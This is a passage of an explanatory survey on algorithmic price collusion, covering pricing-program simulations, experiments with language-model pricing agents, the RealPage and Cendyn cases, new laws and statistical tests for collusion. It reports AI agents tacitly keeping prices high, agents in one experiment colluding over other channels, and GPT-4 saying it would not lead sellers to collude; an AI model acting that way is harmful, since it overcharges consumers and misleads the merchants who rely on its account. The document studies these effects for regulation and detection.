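Suppose the old estimate is 5.80, the program earns 0.304, and the best estimate in the next row is 6.00. The new estimate is 0.85 × 5.80 + 0.15 × (0.304 + 5.70), or about 5.83. The 5.70, which comes from the next row's best estimate, lets the program account for later consequences. If low prices tend to lead to rows with poor estimates, the estimates for low prices fall too. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random to explore. It does this often at first and then less and less.

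The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each set of conditions. The programs consistently learned to charge prices above the competitive level, usually somewhat below the monopoly level. Nobody had told them to cooperate, and they could not communicate. Prices were lower with more competitors, but with three or four firms they were still well above the competitive level.

To see what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues waited until a pair of programs had settled, then forced one to cut its price for a single round. The other program lowered its price in response, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices. The researchers interpreted this as a system of reward and punishment, which is what economists usually mean by collusion.

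Later researchers have confirmed the pattern but disputed the interpretation. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market. After one program was forced to cut its price, its rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs. The program that made the cut gained an average of 0.035 in that round and lost 0.208 afterwards, and the cut was unprofitable overall in 92% of pairs. But when the researchers calculated the best possible plan against each rival, which could involve several price changes, it raised profits by an average of 17.5%. The programs had missed these plans because they had stopped exploring. The punishment therefore usually made a single cut unprofitable, but the high prices also depended on the programs' failure to find more profitable plans.

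### Training time and familiar opponents

The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning, as Calvano and colleagues acknowledged, although prices began to rise much earlier. At one price change an hour, 500,000 rounds would take 57 years. At one a minute, they would take almost a year, and costs and demand would probably change in that time. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) also reports no evidence that Q-learning is especially common in commercial pricing. Firms seldom disclose which algorithms they use, but Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) reports that sellers' learning algorithms are often much simpler than the deep learning behind modern AI.

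Newer methods learn faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, studied programs that could charge any price instead of choosing from a short list. These programs could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds, or about five weeks at one price change a minute. In 36% of simulations, the programs learned to punish a one-round price cut enough to make it unprofitable. In the others, a firm could usually gain from a cut, but typically by only a few hundredths of a percent, a difference too small for a program to learn from easily.

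A firm could also train its program in a simulation before using it. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) took this approach for an experiment because Q-learning was too slow to learn during real trading. The program learned to punish a price cut for one round and then forgive it, a rule that a firm could write by hand.

But a program trained in a simulation will meet rivals it has never faced. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped their programs from learning and matched them with partners from other training runs, the average score on the price version of the index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. The programs all used the same algorithm and had trained in the same market, but they needed the particular opponent they had trained with to keep prices high. Calvano and colleagues had found a similar drop, from about 0.85 to 0.20 on the profit index, but their programs kept learning,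 and profits partly recovered over tens of thousands of further rounds.

Programs also scored lower when they had more prices to choose from. With the same amount of training, their average score on the price version fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.23 with 200. Most real sellers can set prices to the cent. Frick's results suggest that this weakness comes partly from Q-learning, which has to estimate each price separately, and that other methods can still reach high prices when they can choose any price in a range.

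### When a price cut looks worse than it is

Prices can also stay high because the programs wrongly estimate that cutting them would lower profits. Suppose a program usually charges 1.70 and tests 1.57 once, in a round when its rival happens to be testing 1.43. The program earns 0.195, far less than its usual 0.304. If the rival had charged its usual 1.70, the cut would have earned 0.321. A program that never tests 1.57 again after this one bad result will not correct its estimate. The same weakness led language models to avoid whole groups of applicants in the hiring game described earlier.

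Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘Artificial stupidity’ made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised* that Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and a colleague found such an effect in simulated securities markets. Trading aggressively there is like cutting a price, because it can increase one trader's profit while reducing everyone else's. In one version of the experiment, the bots traded cautiously until a large market swing led them all to trade aggressively, which resembles punishment. In another, the bots abandoned aggressive strategies after bad results and never returned to them, even when they would have been more profitable. The researchers called this "artificial stupidity". All the bots earned more than they would have by competing.

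Programs that experiment at the same time can also misjudge which price is more profitable. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, describe earlier work by Hansen, Misra and Pai on two identical programs that follow the same steps. In the test market, both might charge 1.70 in one round and 1.57 in the next. Each would earn 0.304 at the higher price and 0.262 at the lower one, and so would learn to favor 1.70. Neither would observe that it could earn 0.321 by cutting its price alone. This is less likely if each program experiments at random, but other researchers have found that the programs' errors can still become correlated.

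Some of these errors disappear if a program also learns about prices it did not charge. After earning 0.304 at 1.70, for example, it could calculate what it would have earned at 1.57 against the same rival price and update that estimate too. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found this brought prices down to the competitive level when programs considered only immediate profit. To do this, a real seller would need a good estimate of how many customers a lower price would attract, which it might not have if it rarely changes its price.

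Calvano and colleagues argue that high prices caused by poor learning matter less for competition policy, because firms would soon drop a program that performed badly. But this program would appear to perform well. It would earn 0.304 a round, well above the competitive profit of 0.223, and its rival would earn no more. The owner would discover the mistake only by testing lower prices at the right moments. Firms that test their pricing carefully may do this, but others would have little reason to.

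### High prices against a no-regret program

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that high prices can arise without punishment or poor learning. Their argument concerns regret, the extra profit a seller could have made by pricing differently against the same rivals' prices. Let *p*ₜ be the seller's price in round *t*, *r*ₜ the rival's price, and *u*(*p*, *r*) the seller's profit. Over *T* rounds, its regret compared with the best single price is

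regret = max over *p* of Σ *u*(*p*, *r*ₜ) − Σ *u*(*p*ₜ, *r*ₜ).

A no-regret algorithm guarantees that regret per round shrinks towards zero over time, whatever the rival does. Several standard learning methods have this property, which seems reasonable to want in a pricing program because the program won't keep missing an obviously better price.

Now suppose two sellers offer a product that costs nothing to make, and customers will pay up to $1 and all buy from the cheaper seller. Ordinary competition would push the price almost to zero. But suppose one seller ignores its rival and picks a random price between zero and $1 in every round. If the other seller charges *p*, it makes the sale with probability 1 − *p* and earns *p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is highest at 50 cents. A no-regret program will therefore learn to charge about 50 cents. It earns 25 cents a round on average, the random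 seller earns 12.5 cents, and customers pay an average of 37.5 cents.

The random seller can do better by choosing some prices more often than others. With the best fixed mixture of prices, which the researchers calculated numerically, customers pay about 74 cents on average and each seller earns about 37 cents. The random seller charges a very high price often enough that the no-regret program earns as much by charging 98 cents as by charging 40. A small adjustment to the mixture then makes 98 cents the program's best choice. The program sells only when the random seller's price is above 98 cents, and the random seller makes the remaining sales at lower prices.

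The general theorem covers any no-regret program. If the second seller earns at least as much as it would by picking prices uniformly at random, both sellers receive a fixed share of the monopoly revenue, however finely they can set prices. The guaranteed share is small, and the 74-cent figure comes from the numerical work.

This result contradicts the common view among economists that high prices require either threats or a failure to maximise profit. The second seller's prices never depend on what its rival does, so it can't be threatening its rival. The first seller can use a stricter kind of no-regret program, called no-swap-regret, which also ensures that it would gain almost nothing by replacing one of its prices with another every time it charged that price. If it does, neither seller could earn noticeably more by switching to any other algorithm. A law against programs that punish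 price cuts would therefore not stop these sellers from charging high prices.

When both sellers use the stricter kind of program, prices become competitive. The researchers proved the same for a group of common no-regret methods in the market where the cheaper seller takes every sale. Prices are high in their main result because the two sellers use different kinds of algorithm, unlike the case in which identical programs experiment in step. The result also assumes that the first seller keeps its program, that there are only two sellers, and that customers buy the same total amount at any price up to $1. It shows that prices can rise this way, but not how often this happens among real sellers.

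### Language models as pricing agents

A firm can now have a language model set its prices, and the model doesn't need long training in the market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested this with GPT-4 in the same two-firm market in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. In each round, the model received up to 100 rounds of past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous round. It did not receive the demand formula or information about who set the rival's prices. The instructions told it to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation.

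The researchers tested each of two versions of the instructions in 21 runs of 300 rounds. Both versions told the model to explore different pricing strategies. The first added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and included the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Prices were above the competitive level with both versions, but they were substantially higher with the first, and total profits came close to the monopoly level. With the second, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.69 and the collusion index was about 0.55.

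A merchant could easily write either version without intending to affect competition. When asked whether a lower price than a competitor's typically sells more, both kinds of agent answered yes every time, so the difference was not just that one version told the model something new about demand. The researchers also could not reliably lower prices by choosing instructions that economic theory would recommend. When they changed the second version to say that earlier profits were better than later ones, which should make future punishment less of a deterrent, the average price stayed at 1.69 and the model's notes mentioned price wars more often.

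To test whether these notes affected the price, the researchers returned to early rounds of finished runs and replaced the model's plan with a single sentence about avoiding a price war. They did this 3,024 times, and the model's next price was 0.039 higher on average (the monopoly price is 0.92 above cost). They also erased another file of notes each time, which could have caused the increase. But when they erased the same file and inserted a sentence about undercutting the competitor, the price fell by 0.038, so the content of the sentence affected the price.

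This experiment shows that a written plan can change the price, but not that worries about price wars caused most of the original increase. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the models' plans mentioned a price war, although 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Whether language models keep prices high by punishing price cuts is a separate question.

Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, using the first version of the instructions. The average price was 1.79, and average profit gave an index of about 0.43. The index would have been 0.89 if both sellers had always charged 1.79, so prices must have varied between runs, rounds or sellers. GPT-5.2 still charged well above the competitive price, but it earned less profit from high prices than GPT-4 had.

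These agents could communicate only through their prices. Fish and colleagues cite a later experiment by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, in which language models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude. That is much closer to the agreements that competition law already prohibits. Asking the model beforehand would not have warned a merchant about either possibility, because GPT-4 in ChatGPT answered no when Fish and colleagues asked whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers.

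### Markets with different models

Real competitors may use models from different companies. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested this case in a market expanded to four firms, which lowers the competitive price to 1.33 and raises the monopoly price to 2.05. Lee used the cheapest current model from each of four developers (Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash), set to its lowest available reasoning level. Lee ran each of 11 combinations 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. In the table, which covers the last 50 rounds, a run counts as near monopoly if its collusion index is at least 0.6 and as settled if prices had almost stopped changing.

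| Firms in the market | Mean collusion index | Mean price | Runs near monopoly | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 17 | 19 |
| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 16 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 5 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 19 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 6 | 1 |
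| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 5 | 16 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 3 | 5 |

Claude-only markets captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopolist and Gemini-only markets captured 72%, while GPT-only markets captured none on average. In 14 of the 20 GPT runs, prices drifted far above the monopoly level and drove customers away, so the low average does not mean GPT competed. Similarly, in four of the Gemini runs, all the firms stayed at their opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit. The agents described this in their notes as a stable cooperative outcome.

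The opening price explains much of the difference between models. Every Gemini firm opened at 3.00 and every Claude firm at 2.50, both well above the monopoly price. Prices usually fell over the first 30 rounds, after which Gemini changed its price in only 8% of rounds and Claude in 3%. High prices in these markets may result from high opening prices, because the models stopped searching before competition had brought prices down. That would be another form of insufficient exploration, but the experiment did not vary the opening prices to test this.

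Using different models did not reliably lower prices. The market with Gemini and Claude had a higher index than markets with either model alone, and adding Gemini to a DeepSeek market raised the index from 0.24 to 0.73. Only the market with one of each model had a clearly lower index than the average for single-model markets, and this evidence is fairly weak because the result depends on which statistical test is used to correct for the seven mixed markets. Lee reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also found, in an earlier experiment where firms chose quantities instead of prices, that pairing different companies' models did not reliably prevent collusion.

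When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini kept prices high but earned less than DeepSeek, which followed. Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. DeepSeek's lower price won it more customers, and its profit index was 0.87, compared with Gemini's 0.59. An investigator who looked for the firm with the largest profits would therefore find the follower rather than the firm that charged the most.

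Lee's ranking of the four models probably won't last, since developers replace models often and more capable versions may behave differently. The finding that the models differ is more useful, because it means a seller would need a new pricing audit whenever it or a competitor changes models.

### Evidence from real markets

Automated pricing was common before language models. Calvano and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, which found that over a third of the vendors had automated their prices by 2015. Fish and colleagues report that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have recently adopted generative AI tools for pricing, as has Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu. Researchers find it much harder to tell whether such software raises prices, because they rarely know which firms use it, how it works or what the competitive price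 would be.

The best-known field study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), covers German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available around 2017. The researchers did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. According to Lee's summary, profit margins in local markets with two stations rose after both had adopted the software, but not when only one had.

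This pattern suggests that the increase came from the way the two programs responded to each other. If the software had simply helped a station predict demand, a single adopter should have benefited too. But a sudden change in pricing could have another cause, such as a new manager, and stations in markets where both adopted may differ from the rest. The study also doesn't show which of the routes in the simulations the programs followed, if any. If both stations bought from the same vendor, the increase might reflect something the vendor had built into its product.

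Prices can also rise when only one seller has better software. Brown and MacKay (2023, also summarised by Lee) found that prices went up for all sellers when some could change theirs faster than others. A slow seller has little to gain from cutting its price if it knows a faster rival will undercut it almost immediately, so it keeps its price high. The fast seller can then charge slightly less and still earn a good margin. Neither has to learn through trial and error to punish price cuts, because the fast seller's speed already discourages them. In the petrol study, however, a single adopter had no measurable effect, so the results may depend on how quickly the other sellers could already respond.

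*The rise of AI pricing* (Adams, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence. According to Fish and colleagues' summary, the proportion of pricing jobs that involve AI has increased more than tenfold since 2010, and mark-ups have grown faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. A mark-up is the gap between a firm's price and its cost, so it can also grow because costs have fallen or because the firm has become better at charging more to customers who will pay more. Successful firms may also be more likely to invest in AI. To connect the faster growth in mark-ups to the routes in the simulations, researchers would need to know whether a firm's direct competitors had also adopted AI pricing and how each firm's prices responded to the others'.

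## Pricing software shared by competitors

In those simulations, each seller had its own pricing program. Competitors can also buy pricing software from the same vendor, and the software can then link their prices even if the competitors never communicate. Several US court cases concern such software for apartments and hotel rooms.

### How one vendor can raise its clients' prices

The best-documented example is RealPage, the largest US supplier of software that recommends apartment rents. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) on its settlement with the company describes how the system worked. RealPage collected applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy figures from the programs landlords use to manage their buildings. Much of this was private, including the rents tenants agreed to pay after any discount, which advertisements don't show. RealPage trained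 its models on the combined data and used rivals' data again when it calculated a rent for a particular building. The landlord could accept the recommendation, override it or let the software accept it automatically.

Landlords could do all this without contacting each other, since each had its own contract with RealPage. But the department alleged that rival landlords also discussed pricing strategies at RealPage's user meetings.

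Shared software can raise prices even if the vendor only looks for the best price for each client. In the opening subscription market, each firm's sales are 120, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price. Suppose both firms accept every recommendation from one vendor and always charge the same price. When both go from $40 to $55, each firm's sales fall from 80 to 65. If only one firm raised its price, its sales would fall to 50, but the vendor never observes this. Its model therefore estimates sales as 120 minus the price. The most profitable price under that estimate is $60, the same price a single owner of both firms would charge.

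The model makes this mistake because the clients nearly always accept its advice. If the clients often set their own prices, the data would show that a firm gains customers when it charges less than its rival. High acceptance also gives a landlord less reason to fear that its rivals will undercut it, if it expects them to follow the software.

Private data can make high prices more stable. Members of a cartel often cheat by offering discounts that the others can't see, but a vendor that receives every lease can detect these discounts and change the prices it recommends to the rivals. A vendor can also build in a preference for high prices. The Justice Department says RealPage's software had "guardrails", rules that overrode the model and tended to push rents up.

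### Similar advice without private data

Sellers that share a model may receive similar advice even if the model never sees their private data. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyzes a theoretical market in which two sellers use the same language model. The paper describes the model with two parameters. Propensity is the model's internal bias towards recommending a high price, which changes as the model is retrained. Output fidelity is how closely its recommendations follow that bias.

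A simplified version set in the subscription market shows why fidelity matters. In each round, the model favours either $55 or $40, and its propensity is the share of rounds in which it favours $55. It recommends the favoured price to each seller with a probability equal to its fidelity, and otherwise recommends the other price. Retraining then moves the model towards whichever recommendation earned more on average.

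| Propensity | Fidelity | Average profit when told to charge $55 | Average profit when told to charge $40 | Retraining favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | $3,194 | $3,500 | $40 |
| 60% | 90% | $3,447 | $3,329 | $55 |
| 10% | 90% | $3,163 | $3,266 | $40 |
| 60% | 100% | $3,575 | $3,200 | $55 |

At 60% fidelity, the sellers often receive different advice, and the one charging $40 takes customers from the other. At 90%, they usually receive the same advice, so a seller told to charge $55 will probably face a rival that also charges $55. The high price then looks more profitable than it would be against an independent rival. But if the model starts with a low propensity, as in the third row, a seller told to charge $55 faces a rival charging $40 half the time, and retraining moves the model towards competition.

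Cao and Hu found the same pattern in their more general model. Below a critical level of fidelity, prices always become competitive in the long run. Above it, they can settle at either a competitive or a collusive level, depending on the model's initial propensity. With perfect fidelity, the sellers end up colluding fully from any initial propensity between the two extremes. Once the model is heading towards collusion, retraining it less often, on larger batches of data, makes collusion more likely to last, because larger batches average out chance results that might tip it back towards competition.

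A company might choose high fidelity for ordinary reasons, such as wanting the model to give the same answer every time. In the collusive case, the model still occasionally recommends a low price, which makes the pattern harder to recognise. The theory fits a specialised pricing vendor that retrains on its clients' results better than a general-purpose chatbot, whose developer usually doesn't see its users' profits.

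### The effect on rents

The main defence of shared pricing software is that it helps sellers respond to demand. A landlord who notices a slump early can cut rents before apartments stand empty. Better forecasts can even make collusion harder, according to a 2019 paper by Miklós-Thal and Tucker, because each firm is more tempted to undercut the others when it can predict that customers will pay high prices. The Third Circuit cited the paper in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026).

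Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim tried to separate this benefit from coordination in their 2024 paper *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, using data on US apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019. They found that buildings with the software raised rents more in booms and cut them more in downturns than other buildings in the same market, which supports the defence. But they also found higher rents where more buildings used the software. The higher rents alone don't establish coordination, because they could have another cause, such as early adoption in cities where demand was growing.

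High rents can result from high costs or from joint pricing. In the subscription market, two competing firms would charge $60 if each subscriber cost $30 to serve, and a single owner of both would charge the same price if subscribers cost nothing to serve. Calder-Wang and Kim therefore estimated how renters choose between buildings, calculated the costs that each explanation would imply, and tested which explanation fit the data better. The test favoured joint pricing among landlords using the same software over independent pricing. They estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the average mark-up on an apartment.

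In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers extended this method and estimated a larger average harm of $70 a month in buildings that used the software, or $3.8 billion in 2023. Its calculation compares joint pricing with independent pricing, so it measures the harm only if landlords did price jointly. The council was also part of an administration that was suing RealPage. Calder-Wang and Kim's test is the stronger evidence of coordination, although it depends on their model of how renters choose.

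### The RealPage settlement

The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property management companies as defendants the following January. It alleged that RealPage and the landlords violated Section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to share private data and to use software that aligned their rents. It also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software. The department and RealPage announced a settlement in November 2025, and a federal judge in North Carolina approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Rico (2025).

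The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets separate rules for calculating rents and for training the models used to calculate them. RealPage may no longer use other owners' private data when it calculates a rent, with narrow exceptions. For example, if a building has less than two years of its own records, RealPage may use data from a property in a different metropolitan area. For training, RealPage may use other owners' private data only if it is at least 12 months old and comes from leases that are no longer active. Its models may not identify differences between places smaller than a state.

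The settlement also changes the software's features. Any limit on how far a recommendation can move in a day must apply equally to increases and decreases. RealPage may not discourage landlords from overriding a recommendation, and it may offer automatic acceptance only if each landlord sets the limits. A court-appointed monitor can inspect the code and training documents for three years, and the department can extend that period by up to 18 months. The judgment lasts seven years, but the department can end it after four.

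These terms do much more to limit the sharing of private data than to limit similar advice to rival landlords, who can still use the same models and advertised rents. One term does limit similar advice directly. When a building has too little history, RealPage may estimate demand with an artificial curve that uses no private data, but it may not use the same curve for competing owners in one metropolitan area.

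The mistake in the $60 example could also persist after the settlement. RealPage may still use a building's own past rents and occupancy, and if rivals' rents rose and fell together during those years, the records can't show what would have happened if one landlord had cut its rent alone. If landlords now override the software more often, they would gradually correct the mistake by adding data in which rents move separately.

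Renters brought their own class action against RealPage and dozens of landlords. A federal judge in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements worth about $360 million, according to Law360's *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*. The defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court has not decided who is right, according to the official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. A group of states is still pursuing RealPage and argues that the company's settlement with the Justice Department doesn't affect the states' claims (Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

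### Two rulings on the same hotel software

Two federal appeals courts have considered hotels' use of pricing software from the vendor Cendyn. The plaintiffs in both cases alleged a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which the vendor is the hub, its clients are the spokes, and an agreement among the clients forms the rim. Without that agreement, there are only separate contracts between the vendor and each client.

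In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a claim against hotels on the Las Vegas Strip. The plaintiffs had dropped their appeal of the hub-and-spoke claim, so the court considered only the hotels' separate licences for Cendyn's software. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, Judge Bea (2025) reasoned that these licences left each hotel free to set its own prices and did not reduce its incentive to compete. He compared Cendyn to a market research firm that several hotels hire. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

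In July 2026 the Third Circuit let a similar claim proceed against casino-hotels in Atlantic City. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) calls the decision the first federal appeals ruling to let an algorithmic price-fixing claim survive a motion to dismiss. The table compares the two complaints as they stood on appeal.

| Allegation | Las Vegas | Atlantic City |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels send private data to Cendyn | Yes | Yes |
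| Hotels can override its prices | Yes | Yes |
| Acceptance rate | 90%, from Cendyn's marketing | 90% |
| Cendyn uses one hotel's private data to advise rivals | No | Yes |
| Hotels agreed with one another | Dropped on appeal | Yes |
| Result | Dismissed | Proceeds |

The last two allegations explain why the outcomes differed. The acceptance rate does not, although the Third Circuit considered it significant in combination with the others. The Atlantic City plaintiffs alleged that each hotel knew its rivals were also supplying private data and receiving prices based on it. They also alleged that Cendyn told hotels to override its prices only in "need and extreme circumstances," scored them on how often they did so, and led discussions with hotel executives about avoiding price wars.

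The plaintiffs also relied on the hotels' prices, which were 25% higher in 2022 than in 2019 even though the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms. Because casino-hotel guests also gamble, the court would have expected some hotels to cut their rates to fill rooms. It wrote that, apart from collusion, "we can think of no other explanation". Another possible explanation is that each hotel separately found it more profitable to have fewer guests at higher rates. Bea treated such a change of strategy as ordinary business. The Atlantic City plaintiffs will have to address this explanation later, but at this stage they only had to show that an agreement was plausible.

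The two appeals courts disagree less than their results suggest. Bea wrote that the analysis might change if Cendyn had shared hotels' confidential information, and he left open whether a hotel may give a vendor binding control over its prices. The Third Circuit disagreed more directly with the trial judge in its own case, who had wanted the plaintiffs to explain how the algorithm exchanged data. The court held that the plaintiffs could not be expected to know this before they had access to Cendyn's evidence.

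But the courts differ in how suspicious they are of shared software. The American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group, argued that the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would exempt such software from the usual test of whether an agreement does more harm than good. According to Arnold & Porter (2025), federal agencies had told the courts that competitors can break the law by using a common algorithm to set starting prices, even if their final prices vary. The Ninth Circuit accepted that a shared, non-binding price list can be illegal, but only when competitors have agreed to use it.

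Neither court determined whether Cendyn's software combines hotels' private data, and the Third Circuit expressly made no finding about how the software works. An auditor with access to a copy of the system could test for such pooling by changing one hotel's private bookings, keeping all public information the same, and checking whether the recommendation for a rival hotel changes.

### Laws on shared pricing algorithms

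Some states and cities have passed laws that deal with shared pricing software directly.

| Law | In force since | Competitor data covered | What it prohibits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 325 | January 2026 | Public or private, in any industry | Using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing someone to adopt its recommended price |
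| New York's rent-pricing law | December 2025 | Public or private, on rental housing | Knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of a service that combines data from two or more landlords, or using such a service to help landlords avoid competing |
| San Francisco's ordinance | 2024 | Private only, on rental housing | Selling or using software that analyses such data to advise landlords on rents or vacancies |

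AB 325 makes it easier to bring a case under California's competition law, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. Its ban on coercion applies even without an agreement between competitors, but AB 325 doesn't define coercion. If a vendor scored its clients on how often they overrode its prices, a court would have to decide whether that was coercion.

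New York's law covers fewer markets but is stricter within them. It treats landlords' use of such a service as an unlawful agreement, so a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the landlords agreed with one another. RealPage sued in November 2025 to block the law, arguing that it restricts free speech by banning advice based on public data. San Francisco's ordinance permits software that uses only public data, although *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) describes the ordinance as an outright ban on rent-setting algorithms.

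A shared language model of the kind Cao and Hu describe could fall within AB 325's definition of a shared pricing algorithm if it used competitors' public prices. Even then, its users would break the law only if there were an agreement or coercion. New York's law would not apply to a model that gave landlords similar advice without collecting data from them.

In each of the RealPage and Cendyn cases, competitors used the same vendor, and the plaintiffs argued that this involved an agreement. None of the cases decides whether separate algorithms may lawfully arrive at high prices on their own. The three newer laws don't apply to two sellers whose separate programs learn, from each other's public prices, to charge $55 instead of $40.

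## Tests for collusion by algorithms

When competitors run separate pricing programs, an investigator has no shared vendor or contract to examine. That leaves records of prices and sales, experiments on the programs, and any text the programs produce about their decisions. Researchers have developed tests that use each of these. The tests don't all look for the same thing, because researchers disagree about whether collusion means high prices, prices that a seller could profitably change, or prices that rivals defend by punishing cuts.

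### Price screens

Competition agencies already search for human cartels with screens, which are statistical checks for suspicious patterns in prices, bids or market shares. According to the OECD's *Data Screening Tools in Competition Investigations* (2022), 15 of 27 agencies surveyed in 2016 did some screening. Agencies have since become more interested, partly because applications from cartel members offering to confess in return for leniency fell by 64% worldwide between 2015 and 2020. Brazil's agency uses a system called Cérebro to search public procurement data for signs of collusion, such as firms taking turns to win, and in 2018 it opened its first investigation based on the results.

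A simple screen needs only a record of prices. One common version measures how much they vary, using the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of prices / average price.

If a seller's weekly prices average $50 with a standard deviation of $5, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is 10%. A fall to 2% would be suspicious if nothing else in the market had changed. *On suspicious tracks* (2023), a paper on railway procurement, cites several studies in which the coefficient fell while a cartel was active. *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (2020) applies the same formula to the bids in a single tender and combines it with other measures. Another kind of screen checks for prices that rise and fall together.

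Ordinary competition can produce both steady prices and prices that move together. In the two-firm test market from the pricing simulations, the competitive price is 1.47 when each unit costs 1. If costs and demand never change, two competing sellers will charge 1.47 every week, and the coefficient of variation will be zero. If a supplier raises both sellers' costs to 1.10, both prices will rise together to about 1.56. Competing sellers also follow each other's price changes, because a cut by one usually lowers the other's most profitable price.

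An analyst therefore has to rule out costs and demand as explanations before treating a pattern as suspicious, which can be difficult even with good data. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) points out that a program's response to demand or to its remaining stock can resemble strategic behaviour. Algorithms can also keep prices stable for apparently innocent reasons. In the market simulations with language models, some prices stopped moving because the models had stopped searching for better ones.

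Screens also miss cartels that copy the patterns of competition. One established method checks whether firms' bids reflect their costs, as they should if the firms bid independently. *Swimming in Dark Water* (2026) applied it to a real bidding cartel and found that it missed much of the collusion. The cartel's members had ranked their bids by cost, so the order looked competitive even though they had arranged it.

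Firms can coordinate without changing the distribution of their individual bids. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, show this for auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. If two bidders are each equally likely to bid any amount from zero to $1, the higher bid averages 67 cents when they bid independently, but only 50 cents when they always bid the same amount. The seller loses the difference. Because each bidder's own bids have the same distribution in both cases, a test that examines one bidder at a time will do no better than chance at detecting the coordination, however many bids it includes.

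Comparing bidders with each other would reveal the matching, but bidders who haven't colluded can also make similar bids. Xu and colleagues examined 24 days of auctions on the Ethereum blockchain, in which firms bid for the right to assemble the next block of transactions. The ordinary correlation between bidders was so high that a screen with a 5% false-alarm rate could flag only correlations above a cutoff of 0.50 to 0.81. In a separate experiment, bids from two copies of the same language model with different instructions had a correlation of only 0.05, after accounting for each item's features. So shared models can produce some matching, but the measured amount is far too small for such a screen to detect and would probably cost sellers little.

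An auditor who knows what kind of program the sellers use can learn more from their prices. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) proposes a test for two sellers that use Q-learning. The auditor uses the level and spread of their prices to judge whether each owner chose the best settings for itself, given the other's, or whether the settings keep both prices high. An outsider would rarely know enough about the programs to use this test.

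The OECD concludes that screens rarely provide enough proof of a violation. Agencies mostly use them to decide which markets to investigate. This is also a sensible way to use screens for collusion by algorithms, provided the agency has a better test to apply afterwards.

### The regret test

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a test based on regret, the profit a seller missed by not pricing differently. A seller passes if its regret is low enough. In the test market, when two sellers both charge 1.70, each has a regret of about 0.017 a round, because either could have earned that much more by charging about 1.57. When both charge the competitive price, neither has any regret.

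The test depends on which alternatives the auditor considers. Best-in-hindsight regret, the version defined earlier, considers only a single price for every round. Calibrated regret allows a different replacement for each price the seller charged. If *p*ₜ is the seller's price in round *t*, *r*ₜ is the rival's price and *u* is the seller's profit, then over *T* rounds

calibrated regret = max over σ of (1/*T*) Σ [*u*(σ(*p*ₜ), *r*ₜ) − *u*(*p*ₜ, *r*ₜ)],

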